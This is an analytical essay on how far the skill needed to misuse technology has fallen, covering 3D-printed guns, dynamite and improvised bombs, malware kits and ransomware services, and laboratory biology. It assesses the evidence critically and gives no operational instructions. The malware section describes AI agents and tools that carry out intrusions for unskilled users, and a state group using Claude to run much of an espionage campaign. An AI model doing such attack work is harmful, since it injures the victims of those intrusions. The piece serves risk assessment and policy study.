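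Recorded arrests involving 3D-printed guns fell worldwide from 108 in the first half of 2023 to 64 in the first half of 2024, according to *3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady Yet Lower than 2023*. The drop could be due to deterrence, less police attention or slower reporting. Seizures are also a poor measure of how many people make guns, because one person can make many. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (2026) reports that police in Western Australia seized 21 printed guns from a single home in Perth in 2024. In October 2025, joint operations across Australia seized 281 home-made and printed guns or gun parts.

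Researchers describe the importance of printed guns differently. Schaufelbühl and colleagues call them an emerging "cost-effective and reliable alternative" to conventional firearms. *Mitigating the proliferation of 3D-printed small arms and light weapons* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), places them on the "periphery" of the illicit arms trade. Both could be accurate, since a few makers might produce reliable guns while most criminals still get theirs elsewhere. UNIDIR counts at least 52 incidents of extremist involvement with printed guns between January 2017 and August 2025.

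The campaign group Everytown (2025) reports that recoveries of printed guns rose by nearly 1,000 per cent in five years across 20 large US cities. The announcement does not give the starting number, and a rise from 10 guns to 110 is the same percentage increase as one from 1,000 to 11,000.

### Who makes these guns, and how often criminals use them

ATF's information about makers comes from 316 trafficking investigations opened between 2017 and 2021. Agents identified the roles of 390 traffickers, 183 of whom made guns. Among the 383 traffickers whose backgrounds agents reported, 32 per cent were convicted felons and 29 per cent had no known criminal activity. Only 3 of the 421 traffickers of known age were under 18. These figures describe people who sold guns and got caught, so they may not resemble hobbyists or people who make a single gun for themselves. The published backgrounds are mostly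 criminal histories, which do not show whether a maker had worked with metal or machines.

Among people whom police found with home-made guns and whose age ATF knew, the share under 25 rose from 33 per cent in 2017–2021 to 39 per cent in 2022–2023. But these younger people may have bought their guns from older makers.

Police recover home-made guns most often in investigations of illegal possession and other weapons offences. Of the 92,702 that ATF traced, it linked 1,692 to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 to other violent crimes, together about 6 per cent. The true share could be higher, because police listed many of the guns only as "under investigation". Dass found 80 cases since 2018 involving printed guns and people under 25. Somebody fired the gun in only 8 of them, and most of those shootings were accidental or unplanned. Police had usually made an arrest before anyone could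 use the weapon, so the low number does not measure how well the guns work.

Factory guns remain far more common in crime than home-made ones. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports that more than 1.9 million guns were traced in 2017–2021, of which about 2 per cent were suspected home-made guns. The Justice Department reported nearly 1.3 million trace requests for 2022–2023, which makes the home-made share about 4 per cent. ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use, and many home-made guns probably go untraced. But even in California, 84 per cent of the crime guns recorded in 2025 had serial numbers. Everytown found that four manufacturers made 55 per cent of the guns recovered in the cities that reported to it for 2024.

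Most American criminals still find it easier to get a factory gun than to make one, partly because factory guns are so plentiful in the United States through shops, theft and illegal resale. This may differ in countries with strict gun laws, and Dass suggests that such laws are one reason for the growing use of printed guns in Europe.

### How far each skill threshold has fallen

In about 1600, an adult beginner with an instructor probably needed some weeks of training to have an even chance of loading a gun and hitting a nearby target without injuring themselves. With a modern gun, they probably need less than a day. Most of this fall had probably happened by 1900, once metal cartridges and repeating guns were common. Confidence that training time fell is very high, but confidence in the size of the fall is low, because the early figures describe training for battle and come from writers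 who were arguing for or against particular weapons.

Making a gun that fires took a trained metalworker in the seventeenth century. By the early 2020s, at least some people could do it in under an hour with a kit. Kits very likely reduced the skill needed by a lot, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain because nobody has published the share of untrained buyers who succeed. 3D printing has probably reduced the skill needed by people without a kit, though arrest cases cannot show by how much. The decline is partly reversible, because a buyer who can no longer get a kit has to replace the work that the manufacturer used to do.

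## Explosives: what changed after dynamite and what instructions could not teach

Like companies that sell gun kits, explosives manufacturers have done the difficult work for their buyers, in their case since Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. Until then, miners and builders could use gunpowder or a far more powerful liquid explosive that killed many of the people who handled it. An explosion at the Nobel family's works in Stockholm in 1864 killed several people, including Nobel's younger brother.

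Dynamite was the first stable high explosive that people could set off safely, according to Cronin's *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020). Making it was still dangerous, skilled work, but factories now did it. A quarryman had to learn how to use dynamite without getting hurt but needed no chemistry. Ordinary people could buy explosives at a hardware store or by post, and dynamite sold in Oregon for 36 cents a pound.

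Nobel tried to control dynamite with patents and his own factories, but other firms copied it, and as many as 125 varieties appeared. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a review of Cronin's book *Power to the People*, adds that governments were slow to restrict dynamite even after accidents and attacks, because railways and mines depended on it.

The economists Klotzbücher, Krieger and Meierrieks write that dynamite and easy-to-use handguns let "military laymen" carry out spectacular attacks for the first time, but they mention this as background to a study of political exclusion and do not test it. The timing suggests that ease of use was not enough by itself. Whelehan (2012), in *The Dynamiters*, dates the first urban bombing campaign to the 1880s, more than a decade after Nobel's patent, when Irish nationalists based in New York attacked public buildings in Britain.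 Some groups still relied on a specialist. The Russian revolutionaries who assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881 threw bombs made for them by a fellow member who had studied engineering.

### Cronin's count of dynamite attacks

Good data on terrorism begin in about 1970, so Cronin and a team of graduate students built their own databases during ten years of data collection for Cronin's book. The dynamite data cover 1867 to 1934. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of the book, reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Stiles gives the distance as 200 miles and applies it only to Europe.

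Cronin's explanation is that attackers used dynamite that firms made and sold nearby. This is plausible, but the distances are weak evidence for it. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, which is more than the area of England and Wales. Manufacturers also had good reason to build near mines, railways and ports, where many people lived. If most Europeans lived within 150 miles of a factory, most bombings would have happened within that distance even if the attackers got their explosives elsewhere.

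The count is also incomplete. Hammes reports that anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States over the whole period, about three a year. But in 1908 the New York Times reported one a month in Chicago alone. Either 1908 was an exceptional year or the count leaves out many attacks, perhaps because ordinary criminals carried them out. Like the counts of ghost guns, the count leaves out people who tried and failed.

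Cronin chose dynamite because it had an unusually large effect on political violence, and says that the technologies in the book are not a random sample of lethal technologies. Several rival explosives never caught on in the same way. The case therefore shows that an invention can spread from industry to terrorists, but not how often this happens.

According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate dynamite, they continued until the government dealt with the social causes. Stiles reports that Cronin also considers cooperation between European police forces essential, so regulation may explain only part of the decline. People still knew how to use dynamite, so to the extent that regulation worked, it did so by making dynamite harder to get, as California's laws later did with gun kits.

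### Could instructions replace a teacher?

Someone who cannot buy an explosive has to make one, which requires the skill that the factory had supplied. Instructions have circulated for more than a century, and the internet made them available to almost everyone. In the 2000s many officials and journalists assumed that would-be terrorists could train at home.

The political scientist Michael Kenney disagreed. In *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008), he argues that the internet spreads technical knowledge well but practical know-how badly. He uses the Greek word techne for technical knowledge, which someone can set out in explicit steps, as in a manual. He calls practical know-how mētis, which people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular place. Mētis resembles tacit knowledge, but it also includes cunning and familiarity with local conditions, such as knowing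 what would make a neighbour suspicious.

In 2007 Kenney interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including police and intelligence officers, journalists, Muslim activists and a few current or former militants. They disagreed about how much a terrorist has to know, but much of the disagreement was about which task they had in mind. Those who thought terrorism was easy tended to talk about firing a gun, while those who thought it was hard talked about making bombs.

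Kenney also spent most of a day going through online instructions with an explosives expert who advised the British and American governments. The expert thought a competent person could use some of them, but that for every recipe that worked, four or five were "complete rubbish." A beginner could not tell which recipes worked, and anyone with the knowledge to tell would have little need for the instructions. Kenney warns that the sample was too small to be conclusive.

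Kenney's best-known comparison is between two attacks in Britain. In 2007, medical doctors tried to bomb central London and Glasgow airport, and failed. Kenney wrote in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) that they lacked the skill of the "petty criminals" who had bombed London's transport system two years earlier and killed 56 people, including themselves. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. The comparison is a good argument against treating intelligence or education as a measure of skill at misusing a technology, but it involves only two groups, which differed in more than their training.

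Practice lets attackers learn from their mistakes, but it also risks drawing the attention of the police. To stay hidden, some training camps let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day, which leaves them with almost no experience. Suicide attacks worsen a group's lack of experience, because the people who have learned most from an attack die in it. Good policing can thus raise the skill threshold even if instructions remain online.

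Kenney acknowledges some exceptions. The bombers who attacked Casablanca in 2003 and a Cairo bazaar in 2005 reportedly worked from downloaded instructions. Kenney replies that the destructive impact of such bombs "appears limited" and that the attackers may have practised first. The point about practice is reasonable, but the claim of limited impact is hard to accept for Casablanca, where the attacks killed more than 30 people besides the bombers.

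A later exception is the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and injured hundreds. Hammes writes that the two brothers responsible followed instructions from an online al-Qaeda magazine. Federal prosecutors said in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have found the bombs difficult to build without training or help, but no helper has been identified.

Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, restated the argument more carefully, saying that online material is "not particularly useful" for passing on practical experience. That conclusion has held up fairly well where the obstacle is a lack of practice, but less well where it is bad instructions. Errors in a text are at most weak tacit knowledge, and someone who knows better can correct them.

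### What long-running groups learn

A lone attacker who makes a mistake may not get a second chance, but an organisation can learn from its members' failures. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) summarises a study of five groups or movements, including the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought British rule in Northern Ireland from about 1970 until the 1990s. The study divides learning into acquiring information, interpreting it, distributing it to members and storing it. Storage matters most for a group that keeps losing people, because otherwise the group loses a member's knowledge with each arrest or death.

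The IRA lost around 120 members to premature explosions and shooting accidents as it gained experience, according to The Independent's *IRA 'OWN GOALS'*, which adds that accidental explosions happened regularly in the 1970s. The group also divided the work. *Beyond binary*, a study of the roles people play in terrorism, cites research by Gill and Horgan that found separate roles for making bombs and planting them, although one person could do both. Most members who took part in a bombing therefore did not need a bomb-maker's skill, just as most miners could use dynamite without Nobel's skill.

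*Explaining Lethality Variance* compares the IRA's brigades between 1970 and 1998. Brigades with more technical expertise killed fewer civilians and more of their intended targets with their bombs. Since the IRA wanted to avoid killing civilians, this is evidence that skill gave it more control. But according to CAIN, an online archive about the Northern Ireland conflict, civilian deaths fell after the mid-1970s partly because the IRA chose more military targets and used fewer bombs in towns. Better surveillance may also have helped.

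Experience does not seem to make groups deadlier per attack. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* reports no significant relationship between how many deadly attacks a group had carried out and how many people each attack killed. This does not necessarily conflict with the IRA findings, because a death toll is a poor measure of skill when a group is trying to limit it. The comparison also covers only attacks that killed somebody, so inexperienced groups may have failed more often without affecting the result.

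One experienced person can make up for a group's lack of skill. The FBI had judged the group behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing too inept to pose much of a threat, according to RANE's *Stray Mutts Can Still Bite* (2016). Then the professional terrorist Ramzi Yousef arrived in New York and used the group's members, whose own skill had hardly changed, to build and deliver a large bomb that killed six people.

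### Why databases make bombing look easy

The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland built from public reports, is the usual source for success rates. *The Tendency of Terrorist Organizations to Explosive Attacks*, for example, calculates each group's rate as the share of its attacks recorded as successful in the database. Nearly nine in ten entries for 1970 to 2017, across all kinds of attack, are recorded as successful.

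That figure is much too high to use as a beginner's chance of success. The database counts a bombing as successful if the bomb goes off, even if it hurts nobody and misses its target. It also leaves out plots that end before anyone sets out to attack, which removes many failures from the rate.

The database entries also mix very different attackers. Kenney counted 3,996 attacks with explosives between 1998 and 2004, about half the total, and 2,369 with firearms. Many of the explosives were military or commercial products, and the records often do not show whether the attackers made or bought them. An insurgent with a stolen shell and a beginner with a home-made bomb can therefore count equally towards the same rate.

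### The move to knives and vehicles in Europe

From about 2014, jihadist attackers in western Europe increasingly used knives and vehicles. In Kenney's earlier worldwide figures, weapons such as knives and clubs accounted for less than 3 per cent of attacks. Bombings continued, and one killed 22 people at Manchester Arena in 2017.

Bombs were difficult to make, which is one likely reason for the change. Police were watching for preparations, governments had tightened controls on chemicals, and fewer recruits could train abroad and return unnoticed. But the Islamic State group had also told its supporters in 2014 not to wait for training or special weapons, and attackers copied one another. A person acting alone with an everyday object also has less to prepare and fewer people to confide in, so the police have fewer chances to intervene. These changes happened at about the same time, so it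 is hard to say how much each contributed.

The move is still some evidence that bomb-making skill remained scarce, because these attackers had access to far more instructions than the bombers of the 1980s. It is much weaker evidence that a shortage of skill was preventing terrorism in general. The lorry attack in Nice in 2016 killed 86 people, and the driver did not need a bomb-maker. Almost anyone could attack strangers with a knife or a car, yet very few people do. The main limits on such attacks are willingness and the chance of being stopped, so better instructions would change little. But with more skill, people who are already willing could carry out attacks that they cannot manage now.

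### Two attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Several people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack and had asked it about explosives, which Sheriff Kevin McMahill called a "game changer" (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had only supplied information that was already public (Catalini, 2025, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*). Experts interviewed by the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about whether the chatbot's role was a cause for concern (*Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, 2025).

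OpenAI's reply does not settle whether the chatbot helped. Public information can still be hard for a beginner to find, understand or trust, and a chatbot might make this easier. But Livelsberger was an experienced soldier. Police established that he had asked questions, but not that the answers changed what he did or that he could not have found them with a search engine.

In May 2025 a man died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. Prosecutors accused a second man of supplying him with materials. According to federal court papers in that case, the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosions, and the two men had spent time together at the bomber's home and carried out experiments there. The second man died in custody before any trial could test these claims.

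If the court papers are right, the Palm Springs bomber had a chatbot, a supplier, a companion and a chance to practise. Any of these could have mattered, though Kenney's argument implies that the practice mattered most. We can't tell from either case whether the chatbot made an attack possible. We also can't tell from two cases how many people asked a chatbot for similar help and then gave up or failed.

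### How far the skill threshold has fallen

In 1860 a person who wanted to set off a high explosive needed some of a chemist's skill and a willingness to risk being killed. By 1900 such a person could buy dynamite and learn to use it, perhaps in a few days, from somebody who worked with it. The skill needed almost certainly fell a great deal, but "a few days" is a guess, because nobody recorded how long beginners took.

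For people who cannot buy explosives, the skill needed probably rose again as governments restricted sales, then fell somewhat as instructions spread online. An untrained person working alone from published instructions today probably has much less than an even chance of carrying out a bombing as planned. Confidence in that estimate is moderate because it rests on interviews and a few well-known plots rather than a count of attempts. Chatbots may have lowered the skill needed a little further, but the two cases from 2025 provide almost no evidence of how much.

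## Malware: from written code to kits, services and AI tools

A computer program does the work for whoever runs it, unlike bomb-making instructions, which many readers fail to carry out. Anyone who runs a copy on the right kind of computer gets the same result as its author, so one programmer can equip thousands of people who could not have written the program. Malware, software written to do harm, should therefore be an extreme case of deskilling, and security specialists have described it as one since the 1990s. But some of their evidence is weak, and running a program is only one part of most computer crimes.

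### The CERT diagram

The best-known chart of the decline comes from the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that helped organisations deal with break-ins. It appeared in a report on detecting intruders (Software Engineering Institute, 1999) and covers 1980 to 1999. The line for "attack sophistication" rises as new tools appear, while the line for "intruder knowledge" falls. According to the institute, intruders in the 1980s were experts who devised their own methods, but by the end of the 1990s "absolutely anyone can attack a network" with other people's tools.

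The vertical axis runs from "Low" to "High" without units, and the accompanying text cites no data for either line. The GAO, the US government's auditor, published an earlier version of the diagram in *Information Security* (1996), a report to Congress that gives the diagram's source only as the Department of Defense.

The line for attackers' knowledge could hardly have come from CERT's records. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, went through the centre's files on 4,299 incidents. Only 35, less than 1 per cent, contained anything specific about the attackers, and 17 of those noted only that the intruder was a former employee. The staff were there to help victims and tended to write less down once an incident was under control. The files are better on tools, though still patchy, with a tool named in 778 incidents and a toolkit in 185. Ready-made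 tools did spread, with toolkits for taking full control of a computer first appearing in the files in 1992 and programs that scan for weaknesses in 1993.

Richard Pethia, who managed the centre, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that automated tools let "the less knowledgeable" do what sophisticated intruders did. But he also said that intruders in 1988 had mostly relied on widely known flaws and on default or easily guessed passwords. If so, many of them were not experts, and the line for knowledge starts too high. Sophisticated methods were still unusual in the first quarter of 1996, when they featured in 7.5 per cent of the 346 incidents that CERT closed.

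The number of incidents doesn't show whether the skill needed fell, either. Reports to CERT rose from 132 in 1989 to more than 2,400 in 1995, but the internet was growing even faster, and Howard found that successful break-ins per connected computer fell. Better security could have hidden a fall in the skill needed. Most break-ins also went unreported. GAO describes a test in which a Defense Department agency attacked the department's computers 38,000 times and got in 65 per cent of the time. The people running those computers noticed 988 of the roughly 24,700 successful break-ins and reported 267, about 1 per cent of the total.

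The Software Engineering Institute also made the narrower and much more believable claim that novices needed less and less knowledge "to copy and launch known methods of attack", while experienced intruders were getting smarter. The diagram uses a single line for both copying an attack and devising one, which are different tasks.

### Who still needed skill at each stage

At first, people passed around scripts, short programs that carried out a known attack. Many contained an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Users no longer had to find the flaw or write the exploit themselves, but they still had to get the script running, choose a target it would work on, and know what to do if it worked. Experienced hackers called those who understood little of this "script kiddies".

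Virus construction kits, which appeared in the early 1990s, let users choose features from a menu and generated the virus for them. In 2001 a 20-year-old Dutchman, Jan de Wit, used a kit to make the "Anna Kournikova" email worm in a few hours, and it spread around the world. De Wit mainly needed a subject line that people would click on, because the kit's author had already done the programming. However, viruses from the same kit tended to resemble one another, so antivirus companies could learn to recognise them as a family, and making a virus that stayed hidden took more skill than making one that worked.

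Later, criminals began renting out exploit kits, which tried a collection of exploits on the computers of people who visited a web page. Exploits stop working as software companies fix the flaws, but the kit's operators replaced them, so customers needed only to attract victims and find a way to profit. This made customers dependent on the operators, and exploit kits declined after arrests and as browsers became safer.

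Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. Its developers now often supply it to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, list what an affiliate can get from such a supplier: the malware, a way to monitor the attack, and somewhere to store and publish stolen data. The affiliate still has to get the malware into the victim's systems, set a price, and collect and launder the money. Breaking into a company takes practical skill and a good deal of tacit knowledge, much like the work of professionals hired to test a company's security. Affiliates therefore no longer need to be able to write ransomware, but those who attack companies need to know how to break in or have a partner who does. Many victims also lacked the skill to pay in cryptocurrency, so gangs set up customer service to help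 them.

The newest stage is the AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can write code for the user and, increasingly, run the attack. It may also reduce the skill suppliers need. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a case under the heading "No-code malware: selling AI-generated ransomware-as-a-service".

Collier and Clayton conclude that the skill barrier is "nonlinear", because one person who gets over it can usually lower it for others. On this view, the skill needed for a particular attack drops suddenly when someone releases a good tool, instead of falling gradually as in the CERT diagram. It can also rise again when a software company fixes the flaw or the police close the service.

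### How much of the work is for sale

If every part of a computer crime were for sale, a criminal with money would need almost no technical skill. To test how close cybercrime had come to this, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) examined in *Plug and Prey?* which parts of criminal business models people could buy on anonymous online markets, and how fast that trade was growing.

Van Wegberg told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that not everything was for sale on the markets and that there was no evidence of rapid growth. The sellers were generally experienced professionals who offered refunds and customer support. The markets also sold goods such as hacked streaming accounts directly to consumers, but those sales came to only about $7 million from 2011 to 2017.

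This is good evidence that a beginner could not simply buy the parts of a crime and assemble them, at least on those markets at that time. It is weaker evidence about private deals between criminals who already know each other, and the data end before ransomware gangs began to focus on large companies. A service can also be scarce because few people want it, or because criminals can easily do the work themselves.

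Another reason so little of the business is automated, according to Collier and Clayton, is that much of it is dull maintenance. The people who run criminal servers spend their time keeping unreliable systems working, often by trying things at random until something helps. Few of them can automate even the boring parts, and those who can often end up renting their systems to less skilled rivals. Limited research suggests that a criminal market suffers badly when it loses the few people who maintain it. Most other participants need small-business skills, such as marketing and dealing with customers, and never become technically sophisticated.

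News reports obscure this because they tend to call any successful attack "sophisticated". After intruders stole customer data from the British telecoms company TalkTalk in 2015, the company described them as very smart. The culprits included teenagers using a method older than they were, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. Collier and Clayton argue that nearly everyone involved gains by exaggerating. The victim looks less careless, the police have an excuse for not catching anybody, security firms sell more products and the attackers are flattered. The Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* adds that a company may find it easier to claim on its insurance if the attack seems beyond its control.

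The standard for rating something as sophisticated can also change over time. US courts classed 2.9 per cent of frauds as sophisticated in 2005 and 11.7 per cent in 2013. Collier and Clayton cite legal research that attributes the increase to a falling standard rather than cleverer fraud. If the CERT diagram's upper line were based on such ratings, it would rise even if attacks had not become more sophisticated.

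The Belfer Center paper suggests judging intruders' skill by how quickly they work, how many mistakes they make and how ambitious the operation is. In 2014, for instance, intruders wiped many computers at the Sands casino company, but they understood its network poorly and so did less damage than they seem to have intended. Simple tools are weaker evidence of low skill, because capable states sometimes choose them.

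### Groups that could use an exploit but not change it

A 2015 comparison by Gabor Szappanos, a researcher at the security company Sophos, comes close to directly measuring the skill gap between people who write exploits and people who reuse them. He compared several groups that had all used the same Microsoft Office exploit, which its original author had written for one particular version. TechSpective reports that 18 variations of Office had the underlying flaw and that adapting the exploit to others would have taken only minor changes, but none of the groups managed it. Many of their attacks were also poorly tested, and some groups had not noticed that parts of their malware did not work.

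More surprisingly, the groups behind "advanced persistent threats", long-running intrusions that people often attribute to governments, showed less skill at this than ordinary criminals. They still infected their targets, so using the exploit evidently took much less skill than understanding it, let alone creating it.

Szappanos inferred the groups' abilities from what they did, but a group that was already getting into the computers it wanted had little reason to improve its tools. That explanation is less convincing for all of the groups, since a more widely usable exploit would have reached more victims. A larger limitation is that the comparison covers one exploit at one time. It shows that a gap existed but doesn't measure it in months of training or a success rate, so it can't provide a data point for how the required skill changed over time.

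Someone who cannot modify a tool is stuck when the target runs a different version or somebody fixes the flaw it exploits. AI models might narrow this skill gap, since modifying existing code is one of the things they do best.

### What the banned accounts show

The largest published set of cases of criminals using AI comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each user's requests to Claude using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

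Of the 832 users, 560 (67 per cent) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) had used it for "lateral movement", or moving from one computer to others inside a network. This fits the older pattern, in which code is the easiest part of an attack to get from somebody else. But the low figure for lateral movement might also mean that few of these users got inside a network, or that those who did already knew what to do there.

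Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm. Claude graded users' technical skill from their requests and the tools they used. With that grade removed from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining risk was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves.

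That is plausible, but these figures would look much the same if AI had helped beginners attempt more without succeeding at any of it. They count the techniques people used Claude for and do not compare how often skilled and unskilled users succeeded. It is also difficult to judge skill from a conversation, because an expert who leaves everything to the agent may look like a beginner.

The share of users the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Over the same period, use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, while use for phishing (tricking people into giving access) fell by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues conclude that users were moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in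 risk.

The sample is also limited because Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours users who asked for a lot. They had no comparable group working without AI, so the figures do not measure uplift. The figures also lag somewhat behind the technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that only one of its misuse cases, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the company's most capable models. Anthropic chose cases that were notable, not necessarily typical.

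The user with the highest possible risk score was a state-sponsored group, not a beginner. It had built software around Claude to carry out long stretches of an espionage campaign without human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. People chose the aims and made the most important decisions, while the AI did much of the work that would otherwise have required a team.

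### Free AI attack tools in late 2026

By late 2026, ready-made versions of that kind of software were free, so nobody had to build it from scratch. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a class of tools that automate attacks even for people with minimal computer skills. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC that many would-be hackers used to have the intent but lacked the ability, whereas "now you only need the intent to be successful."

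Meyers also said that the tools had found no new kinds of flaw and were doing what people would do, only faster and against more targets. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian joked that his grandmother could use one, but said the main change was speed. The FBI found that some attacks took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. It is hard to infer skill from such a time without knowing who was using the tool or how many other attempts failed.

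A better measurement comes from criminals who forgot to protect their own systems, which let researchers at the consulting firm NorForge watch them use a freely available AI agent. Sanabria (2026) summarises the results in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*. The users seemed to have almost no technical knowledge. About 90 per cent of their attempts failed, and they spent $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful break-in.

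These figures include failed attempts, which almost every other count of gun, bomb or software attacks leaves out. They suggest that "you only need the intent" is an exaggeration for any particular target. But a criminal who wants money often doesn't care which target it comes from. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, someone who tried seven targets would have a slightly better than even chance of breaking into at least one. A bomber whose first device fails may be dead or under arrest, but these users could try another target for about four dollars.

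The sample may not represent beginners in general, because NorForge could see only people careless enough to leave their own systems open. More careful beginners might do better. Most of the successful attacks exploited basic security mistakes, so the success rate reflects the victims' defences as much as the tool's ability. The same users would probably have done much worse against a bank with good security.

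### Less skill, or faster work?

An AI tool could increase attacks by letting unskilled people carry them out, or by letting skilled people carry out more. Only the first is deskilling, but either could produce the same number of victims.

A shortage of time has limited some attackers. Before the 2016 breach of the ride-hailing company Uber, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords. According to Sanabria, it gave them more than 100,000 working logins, and they had used only two by the time of their arrest. They had paid for the skill they needed but lacked the time to exploit the results. An AI agent could have helped them a great deal without reducing the skill anybody needed.

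Counts of software flaws cannot separate the two effects either. Suppose the number of recorded flaws doubled from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1 per cent of them in both years. The number of exploited flaws would have risen from 500 to 1,000, even though the share stayed the same. Attackers might also exploit some of the newer flaws later.

Even such a doubling would be poor evidence about beginners. They mostly reuse attacks on flaws that others have already exploited, so their numbers could grow a lot without raising the count of exploited flaws. Skilled people are more often the first to exploit a new flaw, and they may now be doing it faster.

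To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much training attackers had before they used AI, then compare success rates among people with similar training. Nobody has published such data on real criminals. The evidence that AI speeds up skilled attackers is somewhat stronger, because the espionage campaign is well documented and both of ABC's experts stressed speed. But speed alone doesn't easily explain the NorForge results, because people who apparently knew very little about hacking were breaking into real systems.

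### How far the skill threshold has fallen

In 1990, only a programmer could make a working virus. By 2001, a person with a kit could make one in a few hours, and an AI model can now write one without a kit. The skill needed to make a virus has almost certainly fallen further than the skill needed to make a gun or a bomb, because software costs nothing to copy and its users can safely try again after a failed attempt.

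By late 2026, a person with almost no technical training, a free AI tool and a few hundred dollars probably had a better than even chance of breaking into at least one of many poorly protected systems. Confidence in this estimate is moderate because the evidence comes largely from one group of careless criminals. Security was so weak in the late 1990s that a similar person may have had a fair chance then too, so it is uncertain how far the required skill has fallen.

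The same person probably still has much less than an even chance of breaking into a particular, well-defended organisation and doing serious damage there. Even a state-sponsored group using an AI agent got into only a handful of about 30 targets. This estimate is less certain because failures mostly go unrecorded and the evidence comes from models weaker than the best available by the end of 2026.

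## Benchtop biology: how much of the skill has become routine

Unlike a copied program, which does the same thing on every suitable computer, a copied laboratory procedure can work in one laboratory and fail in another. Living cells react to small differences in water, temperature and handling, and the person doing the work may never find out which difference mattered. Some laboratory work has become routine since the 1980s, but specialists in biological weapons disagree about whether the rest is still too hard for untrained people.

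### What kits and machines took over

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA many millions of times, is one technique that became routine. In the mid-1980s, researchers moved tubes by hand between baths at different temperatures and added fresh enzyme in every round, because the heat destroyed it. Within a few years they had an enzyme that survived the heat and a programmable machine that changed the temperature for them. Companies then sold the ingredients ready-mixed. Each change removed a task that a person had had to do correctly dozens of times in a row. Tucker lists PCR among the techniques that deskilling had already reached by 2011, and says that undergraduates and even advanced high-school students could use a few of them.

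A kit mostly replaces weak tacit knowledge, because the manufacturer has already worked out which details matter, measured the ingredients and tested the instructions. It helps less when a scientist departs slightly from the tested instructions. Tucker cites research on molecular biologists which found that a kit does not necessarily remove the need for know-how in a particular experiment.

With commercial DNA synthesis, people no longer need the skill to make DNA themselves. A customer orders a sequence online, and a company makes the molecule and posts it within days or weeks. The customer still has to know which sequence to order and what to do with the DNA when it arrives.

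Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the user's own laboratory. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* (2023), a Nuclear Threat Initiative report that draws on more than 30 expert interviews, predicts that they will move DNA production away from central suppliers. The report's concerns are mainly about oversight, and so about access rather than skill. The suppliers' customers already didn't need to know how to make DNA, so replacing the supplier with a machine probably changes the skill required much less than commercial synthesis did.

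Automation has gone furthest in reading DNA. A machine described in synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year, and starting a run takes about an hour of a person's time. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) reports that virtually any laboratory could obtain standard robots for other laboratory work, but that using the results of one test to decide what to change in the next could still take a great deal of expertise.

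AI models have started to do some of that thinking. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by researchers from OpenAI and a biotechnology company, describes a model that planned experiments for a fully automated laboratory to carry out. It reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier method. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes another experiment, in which the model proposed eight to ten variations of a standard reaction in each round. Human scientists carried them out, and the best results went into the next round.

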